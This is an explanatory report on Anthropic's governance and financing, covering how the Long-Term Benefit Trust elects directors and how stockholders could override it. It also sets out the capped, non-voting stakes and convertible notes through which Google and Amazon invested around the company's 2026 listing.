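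The Trust's property is Class T stock, which Anthropic added to its charter when it closed its Series C round in May 2023. The stock carries no economic rights and no vote on general matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement, but its holder elects and removes the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), notes that the Trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when the company merged them into one. This change did not affect the Trust's power, because nobody else holds Class T stock.

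A purpose trust has no beneficiary who could sue a careless trustee, so someone else needs that right. The trust agreement gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues don't specify the size of the stake or the holding period. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, but its duties serve only to ensure that Delaware law and courts govern the Trust.

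### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, and investors have no part in the process. Each trustee serves a one-year term and needs the support of the others to stay for another. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they can appoint someone the company would not have chosen.

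The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, according to the company's July 2026 announcement of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). The aim is to keep them from gaining when the share price rises. Paying them a fixed fee would be compatible with that aim, although trustees who depended on the fee might be reluctant to upset the company.

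Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms by January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The four trustees were then Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security. The Trust does not seem to have had five trustees since the end of 2023.

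Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rule against financial stakes. The rule covers what trustees own while they serve, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic also has a reason to please its managers. Cuéllar went from overseeing the company to working for it in about seven months, so evidently no long waiting period applied. Nothing suggests that he had such a job in mind, and when he joined the Trust he was planning to return to Stanford University that summer.

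The trustees' backgrounds have changed as well. Christiano was a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The four trustees of October 2026 are best known for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This mix of backgrounds may suit a company that affects society in so many ways, but it could leave the trustees more dependent on Anthropic's staff to judge how dangerous a model is.

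Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the Trust's independence. It could do both, because founders who care about safety would look for trustees who share their views, and such trustees might hesitate to overrule them. This makes little difference to investors, since neither the founders nor the trustees are there to represent them.

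### What the trustees can find out and what they can do

The Trust decides who fills its seats on the board, but on most other matters it can only try to persuade the company. The registration statement says the Trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). The trustees do not approve models, budgets or sales contracts, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive, though the board can.

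The trustees have better access to company information than ordinary stockholders. Under an agreement with Anthropic, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the shares. According to AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, from July 2024 the charter gave the Trust five calendar days to intervene in a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of all votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold. With the threshold at 50%, an investor could buy 49% of the votes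 in one deal without triggering this notice.

The Trust's right to be notified of a decision does not include the power to veto it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions, but it would have to do so through its directors. If the trustees heard that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered too dangerous, they could first try to persuade the managers. If that failed, they could ask the four directors they elected to raise the matter at a board meeting, where four of the seven votes would be enough to stop the release.

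Those directors may disagree, and like an investor's nominees, they cannot simply take orders from whoever elected them. The trustees could then remove them and elect people who share the trustees' view. That would be slow and very public, and the new directors would have to make a hard technical decision in their first days on the board. The trustees would also need to learn of the release early enough. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to leave such a decision to the board. The board has the legal authority to make the decision itself, but it can do so only if it knows the decision is pending.

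The Trust's power also deprives public investors of some ordinary protections. Because one holder controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from certain rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. One of those rules requires an independent committee to handle board nominations. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

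### How new investment brought the Trust's power forward

Anthropic gave the Trust its power to elect directors in stages. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then a majority of three. Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement that it phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought that a young company works best with simple governance, and that checks matter more once its products affect many people.

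The charter set the last stage by a formula. The Trust would gain its third seat at the earlier of two dates:

- 24 May 2027, about four years after the Series C
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total

The second date arrived earlier, so investors' money brought the Trust's majority forward by about two and a half years. AI Lab Watch read the charter in June 2024 and found that the Trust would be able to elect two directors from July of that year and three from November. Counting back eight months from November puts the board's determination in March 2024.

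An investor who put in $1 billion before the company reached $6 billion therefore helped bring forward the date when stockholders lost the right to elect most of the board. The formula also made it harder for the company to delay the Trust's power as it grew richer. The board still had some control over the timing because the eight months ran from its determination. Reluctant directors could have tried to put it off, but not beyond May 2027.

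In return, the charter amendment that created Class T stock also created a board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill. In October 2026 Yasmin Razavi held the seat elected by preferred stockholders. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter had required the company to get approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board for certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. On a board of five, 61% means four votes, so three Trust directors could not have approved such a matter by themselves. The September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, but it still gave other holders some protection against dilution if the preferred stockholders' director did not approve certain issues of new stock.

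### When the Trust filled its seats

The Trust was slower to elect directors than the charter allowed.

| Seats the Trust could elect | From | Director who brought it to that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Autumn 2023 | Jay Kreps, announced in May 2024 |
| 2 of 5 | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| 3 of 5 | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, early 2026 |
| 4 of 7 | By April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 |

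Kreps ran the software company Confluent, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, and Narasimhan was chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Anthropic did not say the Trust had chosen Liddell, but loops inferred it by elimination, because other stockholders had filled the remaining three seats.

Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board. By then the Trust had been entitled to elect a majority for about seventeen months. The trustees may simply have been careful, since few people are qualified for the job and free of conflicts of interest, and they could have filled the empty seats quickly if a crisis had come in 2025. But during those months, most of the directors making the board's decisions owed their seats to other stockholders.

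The Trust's actual majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other stockholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive and a director, could cast the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. The Trust was still entitled to a fourth director, so it could have regained its majority whenever it found somebody suitable.

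The vacancy did not give outside investors control. Common stockholders had elected two of the three other directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and only Razavi held a seat that belonged to preferred stockholders. Investors needed the support of both Amodeis to outvote the Trust's directors.

The Trust's choices do seem to have mattered for the board's work on safety. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL, and Hastings was the lead independent director. Neither committee member had made a career in AI safety, so they too would have needed to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside experts.

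### How stockholders could override the Trust

The Trust's designers did not want it to be unconditionally permanent, and Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it. First, the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. This limit prevented the Trust from rewriting the rules with directors it had chosen. Third, under the supermajority override, a large enough majority of stockholders could change or remove the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

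Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large that majority had to be. In June 2024 Stein-Perlman found the answer in the charter, which required stockholders either to pass a vote class by class or to assemble a very large share of all the votes. Both requirements became harder to meet in November 2025, one year after the phase-in ended.

The class-by-class vote required separate approval from the holders of the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock and the rest of the voting preferred stock. The charter didn't require the consent of employees or other holders of common stock. The table below applies the rules to an invented company with 100 votes.

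| Group | Votes held | Needed until November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20 | A majority: more than 10 | 75%: 15 |
| Series A investors | 10 | A majority: more than 5 | 50%: 5 |
| Later investors with voting preferred stock | 40 | A majority: more than 20 | 75%: 30 |
| Employees and other common stockholders | 30 | None | None |
| Total | 100 | Just over 35 | 50 |

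In this example, holders of little more than a third of the votes could have met the first test before November 2025. AI Lab Watch judged the threshold that applied until then "pretty low". But later investors could not pass the class vote without the founders, however much stock they owned. They also needed at least half of the Series A, so the holders of those shares kept a veto over this route, although the round had supplied less than 0.1% of the money Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Jaan Tallinn and some of the round's other backers are known for funding work on the dangers of AI.

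Under the second test, an override needed 75% of all votes, regardless of class, until November 2025 and 85% after that. Holders of more than 25% of the votes could block an override before the change, and holders of more than 15% could block one afterwards. The founders in the example, with 20 votes, could have blocked an override by themselves only after the change. The employees, with 30, could have blocked one throughout if they voted together.

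New funding could weaken such a block. If the company in the example sold 34 new voting shares to investors, the founders would have 20 votes out of 134, or 14.9%, and could no longer stop the other holders from reaching 85%. Raising money by selling voting shares could therefore both bring forward the Trust's seats and make the Trust easier to override. If the investors bought non-voting shares instead, the founders would keep their 20% of the votes.

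The charter excluded non-voting preferred stock from both tests, along with the votes of the Class T stock. Google and Amazon therefore could not use non-voting stock to help remove the Trust or protect it. Excluding non-voting shares also gave each voting share more weight. For example, FTX's 7.84% stake was about half of what a holder would later need to block the 85% vote. If half of a company's shares have no votes, however, an investor with 7.84% of the company in voting stock has 15.7% of the votes, which is enough to block it.

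The charter did not list who held the shares, so readers could not tell from the charter alone who could reach or block 85%. Under its terms, outside investors could reach 85% only if the founders agreed or if the founders and any allies together held no more than 15% of the votes.

Another obstacle in the charter may have mattered more than the percentages. According to AI Lab Watch, any amendment to the main provisions on the Trust also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a full board of five. Once the Trust had filled three of those seats, at least two of its directors would have had to vote to weaken it. On a full board of seven, six directors would have had to agree, including at least three of the Trust's four. The trustees could also remove a Trust director who seemed likely to vote against them.

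This is hard to reconcile with an override that works without the trustees' consent. If stockholders could override the Trust only by amending the charter, the trustees could probably have blocked the amendment through their directors once they had filled their seats. Either the override was much weaker than Anthropic's description implied, or the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, provided another route. Stein-Perlman suspected that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust came from that agreement. The charter as amended in September 2026 had no provision that let stockholders override the Trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. After reading the amended charter that October, loops also presumed that the trust agreement contained the override mechanism.

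### Was the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the Trust earlier in 2024, before he had seen the charter. His AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the public information was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust by a supermajority of unknown size. He worried that Amazon and Google might hold a large fraction of the shares, so that a few profit-seeking companies could easily reach that supermajority. He also did not understand what it meant for stockholders to "enforce" the Trust, and he saw no sign of the director the Trust had been due to elect in autumn 2023.

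He argued that the override could constrain the trustees even if stockholders never used it. Trustees who knew that stockholders could abolish the Trust might avoid any decision that would provoke them. The Trust would then seem to work smoothly, and outsiders would see no vote or dispute that suggested otherwise. He also thought that Anthropic could easily publish a percentage, so its silence suggested that the details would look bad.

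Stein-Perlman accepted that other groups might need some power over the Trust, and he did not ask for it to be impossible to remove. His view was therefore closer to that of the Trust's drafters than the title of his post suggests. Morley and colleagues had already defended the override as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Trustees choose their own successors and no investor can vote them out, so somebody would need a way to stop them if they became incompetent or began to use the company for some cause of their own. Anthropic also called the design an experiment, said that people rarely get something like this right on the first try, and said it was not yet ready to recommend the Trust to other companies.

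The difficulty with this defence is that stockholders could use the override for any reason. A majority large enough to remove trustees who had gone wrong could also remove trustees who had delayed a profitable model. The Trust was protected by the size of the required majority and by who had to be part of it. Under the charter, investors could not use the class vote without the founders, which supports the drafters more than the critic. That requirement would have protected the Trust poorly, though, if the founders themselves had wanted to be rid of it. Until November 2025, founders with a majority of their group's shares needed only a majority of each of two groups of investors, plus the required votes on the board.

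Anthropic had also said that the required supermajorities would rise as the Trust's power phased in. In the charter they rose once, a year after the phase-in finished, so stockholders could still use the lower threshold during the Trust's first year with the right to elect a majority of the board. AI Lab Watch wrote that Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these provisions, but that it might refer to the trust agreement.

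Later disclosures settled several of Stein-Perlman's doubts. The charter showed the thresholds and that non-voting preferred stock did not count towards them, which removed much of the worry about Google and Amazon. Kreps's election in May 2024 showed that the Trust could fill a seat, though not why it had taken so long. On enforcement, an independent person told him that the clause was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the Trust's rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it. This explanation fits the structure of a purpose trust, where somebody must be able to sue in place of a beneficiary. Even so, a large stockholder might use a lawsuit over an alleged breach to pressure the trustees.

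The trust agreement itself stayed secret much longer. In early October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that the Trust was apparently party to and that might have limited its choice of directors. On 26 October the company filed its trust and founder agreements with its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Investors who had bought shares privately over the previous three years may have seen the terms before the filing, but the public, which the Trust exists to protect, had not. By then Anthropic was preparing new rules for the listing, which Mowshowitz reads as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

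A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that is ineffective in practice. The disclosures are mostly about design, and they make the claim that the Trust was powerless against investors look too strong. Whether the Trust would be effective in practice is harder to judge. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within four days, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same kind of resistance if they used their directors to stop a valuable product, since investors could sell their shares and employees could threaten to resign without needing 85% of the votes.

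## Google's capped stake without votes

Google, one of Anthropic's largest investors, has backed the company since early 2023. It also sells Anthropic computing power and competes with it through its Gemini models. Google's terms limited its stake to 15% of the company and gave it no votes, so it could not take part in the stockholders' override of the Trust, which counted only voting shares.

Unlike the lack of votes, the ownership cap limits how much of Anthropic's value Google can collect and how many shares it could later sell to a buyer who could vote them.

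### From $300 million to a $40 billion commitment

| When | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $300 million | A stake of roughly 10% |
| By March 2025 | More than $3 billion in total | Several deals, which left Google with 14% and no votes |
| September 2025 (planned) | $750 million | Convertible debt |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | Cash, at a $350 billion valuation |
| Between April and November 2026 | Apparently $10 billion | Part of a further $30 billion that depended on targets |
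| November 2026 | $10 billion | Class N stock, bought alongside the listing |

The reported terms of the first deal are inconsistent. Fortune (2023) took the $300 million price and the 10% stake from the Financial Times, and a valuation of roughly $5 billion from the New York Times. At that valuation, $300 million would buy only about 6% of the company. Google may have paid a lower price per share than the valuation implies, or one of the newspapers may have reported a wrong figure.

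Press reports later described a Google commitment of up to $2 billion in October 2023 and another investment of about $1 billion in January 2025. With the first purchase, these add up to about $3.3 billion, which matches the table's total for March 2025.

The 2026 commitment was more than ten times as large. According to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said on 24 April that Google would invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Google would also support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. Rijo reports that the contracts Anthropic published in October tie the $30 billion to revenue, but the company blacked out the targets and several of the prices at which financing from Google and other suppliers converts into shares.

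A March 2026 agreement also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the listing price. Any purchase would reduce the remaining financing by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), so the option did not raise the total to $50 billion. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts the remaining financing at $20 billion before the listing and $10 billion after it. Anthropic had therefore apparently drawn the first $10 billion of the conditional money by then. If Google made every payment in the table, it had put in about $34 billion by the end of November 2026.

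### What the court papers disclosed

Google kept the size of its stake secret for two years. In March 2025, *Inside Google's Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic* (Metz, Grant and McCabe, 2025) reported it in the New York Times, based on papers Anthropic had filed in an antitrust case against Google. Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. The official court documents had such details blacked out, but Anthropic's lawyers had sent out the unredacted version, according to the technology writer Siegler.

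Without an observer seat, Google could not follow the board's discussions, though it could still learn a good deal about Anthropic as a supplier.

Anthropic wanted to keep Google as an investor, so it had some reason to stress how little control Google had. But these were specific contract terms in papers for a federal court, and the company's 2026 prospectus also describes Google's shares as non-voting.

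The papers also disclosed the $750 million of convertible debt planned for that September. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* says this would bring Google to the maximum Anthropic agreed to in 2023. The arithmetic supports this. At Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, Google's 14% was worth about $8.6 billion. If the $750 million had converted at the same valuation, Google would have owned about $9.4 billion of a $62.3 billion company, or 15.0%.

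### Why the Justice Department sought a sale and then dropped it

The Justice Department brought the case, *United States v. Google LLC*, in 2020 over Google's dominance of internet search. Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. That November, the department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search.

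People had begun to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. The department worried that Google could use its money to gain influence over the companies most likely to challenge it. Google's lack of votes at Anthropic addresses only part of this worry. Google could not order Anthropic to stay out of search, but because it owns 14% of the company, it profits when Anthropic does well and has somewhat less reason to compete hard against it. And, as with the Gulf funds, the hope of another investment could make a rival reluctant to provoke Google.

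Anthropic opposed a forced sale of Google's stake. Thurrott reports that co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI startups. A sale of the whole stake would have been nearly ten times the size of the FTX estate's $884 million sale a year earlier. Many of the likely buyers were investors Anthropic was counting on for its next funding rounds. OpenAI would have kept Microsoft's backing.

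In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. It said evidence from AI companies had persuaded it that a ban could have unintended effects in a fast-changing industry. The change of administration in January may also have played a part, though the department still sought the sale of Chrome. Google still had its Anthropic stake after Mehta ruled on remedies that September.

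A sale forced by the government might also have put more votes in outside hands. If Google's shares had then carried the conversion right that Class N stock has now, each share would have gained a vote when an unaffiliated buyer bought it. Several new voting stockholders would then have replaced an investor that had a conflict of interest.

The case also suggests that Google had its own reasons to accept weak terms. A small stake without votes is easier to defend to competition authorities, including the British regulator that had reviewed the partnership, than a large one with a board seat. Because Anthropic's founders wanted to keep control and Google wanted to avoid appearing to have it, outsiders cannot tell from the terms alone which side asked for the cap.

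### What happens when new money would breach the cap

Anthropic and Google let part of Google's investment come in as debt, so that Google can keep investing when it is close to its ownership cap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes the terms for the listing. If Google's full purchase would take it above an ownership threshold, presumably the 15% cap, Anthropic could issue it fewer shares. Google would put the remaining money into a *rollover note*, a loan that can turn into shares later.

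Amazon has rollover notes too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, these convert at the end of a quarter if there is room under Amazon's cap, and Anthropic repays whatever is left in cash when the notes fall due. The table below assumes a Google note would work the same way. It uses an invented company with 1,000 shares at $100 each, in which Google owns 140 shares and has agreed to invest another $3,000.

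| Step | Google's shares | All shares | Google's stake | Money in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the investment | 140 | 1,000 | 14.0% | $0 |
| Google invests $3,000 | 151 | 1,011 | 14.9% | $1,900 |
| Other investors buy 200 shares | 151 | 1,211 | 12.5% | $1,900 |
| The note converts | 170 | 1,230 | 13.8% | $0 |

If Google had taken all $3,000 in shares at once, it would have owned 16.5%. With the note, the company still gets the whole $3,000 on the first day, but Google never owns more than 15%. Google receives the rest of its shares once other investors have bought enough stock to keep its stake within that limit.

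The cap would limit Google's ownership by making Google a creditor while it waits. A stockholder usually cannot ask for its money back, but a lender can demand repayment when the loan falls due. If the company in the example sold no more shares and ran short of cash, it would still owe Google $1,900.

### The purchase at the listing

Anthropic's preliminary prospectus assumed a price of $74 a share, the middle of the expected range. At that price, $10 billion would buy 135,135,135 shares, and the company projected that Google would own 13.7% after the listing.

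The final price was $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November. Since Google had committed a sum of money and not to a number of shares, the higher price gave it fewer:

- at $74, $10 billion ÷ $74 = 135,135,135 shares
- at $83, $10 billion ÷ $83 = 120,481,927 shares

That is about 14.7 million fewer, or 11%. Anthropic had also decided to sell the public 956 million new shares instead of 801 million, which further diluted existing shareholders. The final prospectus listed Google's holding as 1,774,959,745 shares, or 13.4% of the company, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

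Two days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it had issued 313,253,007 Class N shares at $83 each to Google and six other companies, for about $26.0 billion. The announcement did not break the total down by buyer, but the seven purchases in the final prospectus add up to exactly that number of shares when Google's is counted in full. Google therefore received shares for its entire $10 billion, and none of the money went into a rollover note.

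The banks that managed the offering also used their option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic, which reduced Google's stake to 13.3%. The percentage depends on which shares one counts. The 13.3% figure includes about 847 million shares that Anthropic has put into its own Public Benefit Fund. These are legally outstanding, but accountants leave them out because a wholly owned subsidiary holds them. Without them, Google's stake is 14.2%. It is below 10% if one instead includes all the shares that Anthropic might have to issue to employees, Amazon and others.

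### Did the cap hold?

Google's reported stake in Anthropic has never exceeded 15%. Google owned 14% in March 2025 and between 13% and 14.5% after the listing, using either method of counting the shares then outstanding.

The period in between is harder to check. In June 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) still gave the stake as roughly 14%, but that figure came from 2025 court documents. Google's $10 billion purchase in April 2026 would have bought about 2.6% of Anthropic at its February valuation of $380 billion. If Google had still owned 14% just before that purchase, it would have owned about 16% afterward.

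To stay within the cap, Google must have owned less than about 12.8% beforehand or taken some of its investment as notes. Dilution could easily have brought its stake below that level. The February round alone would have cut a 14% stake to 12.9% if Google bought none of it, and the $13 billion round of September 2025 would have cut the stake further.

The cap probably held, largely because other investors put in so much. Google's total investment rose from a little over $3 billion to about $34 billion between March 2025 and November 2026, while its percentage fell slightly. If Anthropic had relied on Google for most of its money in that period, it would have had to refuse some of that money, take more of it as loans or raise the cap.

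A percentage cap also sets no fixed limit on the stake's dollar value. Fifteen percent of Anthropic was worth $750 million at the $5 billion valuation reported in 2023 and about $166 billion at the listing price. Google could therefore gain a much larger financial interest in how Anthropic fared without coming any closer to the cap.

Notes go further, because they let Google supply more money than the cap would allow it to turn into shares. Google did not need this at the listing, but it may need it for the $10 billion that remains. The 2026 contract is a note purchase agreement, so that money will probably come as notes from the start. Whether Google could convert them all depends on the conversion price and on how the contract counts shares. Suppose Anthropic issued no other stock in the meantime:

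| Shares counted | Google's stake if $10 billion converts at $83 | Price below which it would pass 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All legally outstanding shares | 14.1% | About $37 |
| The same, without the Public Benefit Fund | Just under 15.0% | About $82.50 |

The same money buys more shares at a lower conversion price, so the cap is most likely to bind when Anthropic's stock has fallen. The stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner. On the narrower count, a fall of about 7% from that price would stop Google from converting all of its notes at the market price. Anthropic would then owe Google the rest as debt, at a time when other investors were already losing confidence.

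Whether the note gets around the cap depends on the cap's purpose. If the purpose is to limit Google's ownership, the note complies, because it cannot convert above 15%. If it is to keep Anthropic from depending too heavily on one rival's money, the note defeats it, since Anthropic would rely on the $10 billion just as much if Google had lent it. The disclosed terms fit the first purpose better, because they limit how much of the company Google can own but let it provide as much financing as the two sides agree on.

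### What Google could still do

Google's stock gives it no power to make decisions at Anthropic and almost none to block them. Delaware law gives Class N holders a separate class vote, but this does not give Google a veto because Amazon owns more Class N stock.

The conditions on Google's money give it more influence than its shares do. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and this caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target, the company could lose billions of dollars of Google's financing on top of the sales. Google would not need to vote or even contact Anthropic, because the contract already rewards Anthropic for growing quickly. Since Anthropic blacked out the targets, outsiders cannot tell how often a cautious decision would put the money at risk.

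This pressure may have been mild in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, and the company seems to have met the conditions for the first $10 billion within months. Zinner also notes that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Google's purchase at the listing weakened the conditions further, because it gave Anthropic $10 billion that the company might otherwise have had to earn by hitting targets. The other $10 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the listing and the private sale. The company could probably miss a target and do without that money, but it would find it much harder to do without Google's chips.

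## Amazon's convertible notes and non-voting shares

Amazon paid Anthropic about half as much as Google did but ended up with more of the company, mainly because it agreed in 2023 and 2024 to lend Anthropic money that it could later exchange for shares at prices fixed in advance. After the November 2026 listing, Amazon owned 14.5% of Anthropic, again without ordinary votes, and held loans that could convert into another 1.5 billion shares.

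### $18 billion paid and $15 billion conditional

Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023. By mid-2026 it had promised a total of $33 billion and paid $18 billion of that.

| When | Amount | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to late 2025 | $8 billion | Convertible notes | Paid |
| April 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred stock (Series G) | Paid |
| By the end of June 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred stock (Series H) | Paid |
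| Until about May 2029 | Up to $15 billion | Notes or, since the listing, common stock | Depends on milestones |

Amazon's first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), puts its total investment in Anthropic at $8 billion. Amazon paid this in instalments, including $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025).

In April 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. It also got an option to invest up to $5 billion in later funding rounds, with any such investment deducted from the $20 billion. Amazon then bought $5 billion of Series H stock, which left $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The maximum total therefore stayed at $25 billion.

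Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the April deal valued the company at $350 billion before the new money. Amazon probably paid the same price as the investors in February's $30 billion round, because that round's $380 billion valuation probably included the $30 billion. Bloomberg, however, took the lower figure as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms. Amazon still got a bargain, because by April other investors were offering to buy at more than $800 billion. Google got the same $350 billion valuation a few days later. Anthropic seems to have rewarded both suppliers with cheap shares without giving them votes.

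None of the remaining $15 billion was available at first. Portions become available as Amazon delivers computing capacity under its cloud contract, and Anthropic can then decide whether to draw them. The arrangement expires 30 months after the listing.

Google's conditional money depends on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity Amazon delivers. Anthropic would therefore not directly lose any of Amazon's $15 billion if its board delayed a model and lost sales. But if Amazon delivered late, Anthropic would wait longer for both the capacity and the money. Anthropic blacked out the units of capacity in the published contract, as Rijo reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much Amazon must deliver to release each $1 billion.

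### What Amazon gained and gave up as a lender

The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that, just before the listing, Amazon's unconverted notes had $6.2 billion of principal and could convert into 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times the principal. By contrast, $5 billion would have bought about 85 million shares at the Series H price of $58.90.

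Until a note converts, its holder is a creditor. If Anthropic had failed in 2024, Amazon could have claimed repayment before stockholders received anything. But lenders normally don't have even the class vote that non-voting stockholders get, and directors of a solvent company owe them only what the contract and the general law require. Amazon's quarterly report mentions no votes, vetoes or board seat attached to the notes.

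Amazon converted some of its notes into non-voting preferred stock in early 2025 and more in early 2026. The stock added only the few rights that any non-voting stockholder has.

Amazon had several reasons to accept such weak rights. The notes protected it if Anthropic failed and gave it cheap shares if Anthropic succeeded. It also expected to profit from selling Anthropic cloud computing and chips and, like Google, it faced a review by Britain's competition regulator.

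Accounting may have mattered too. Under US rules, an investor with significant influence over a company usually has to include its share of that company's profits and losses in its own results. Amazon does not account for its Anthropic stock this way. A board seat or a large block of votes could have required Amazon to report its share of Anthropic's losses, though Amazon has not given this as a reason.

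Anthropic had another reason to keep Amazon out of its board meetings. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to buy up to $35 billion more of its stock. An Amazon observer would have worked for a major investor in Anthropic's closest rival.

### A 12% cap and a 14.5% stake

Before the listing, outsiders could only estimate Amazon's stake because they didn't know how many shares its notes would convert into. Amazon valued its holdings at $190.4 billion in June 2026. INDmoney divided that by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation and got 19.7%. The preliminary prospectus projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing, and the final prospectus projected 14.6%. The banks' purchase of extra shares, which Anthropic confirmed when the offering closed, reduced this to 14.5%.

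Amazon does have an ownership cap, and at 12% it is lower than Google's, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, gives as 14.99%. The likely reason Amazon can own more than 12% is that its cap uses a larger count of shares. Amazon held 1.936 billion shares after the offering. If it converted just enough notes to reach the cap, the count must have been about 16.1 billion:

- 1.936 billion ÷ 12% = 16.1 billion

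Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding at that point, or 18.1 billion including all the shares it might have to issue to employees, Amazon and others. The cap therefore probably includes some of those unissued shares.

At the listing, Amazon converted some of its notes into 293 million shares. The rest became rollover notes, which give it the right to 1.548 billion more shares as room opens under the cap. If Amazon had converted all its notes at the listing, it would have owned 23.6% of the company.

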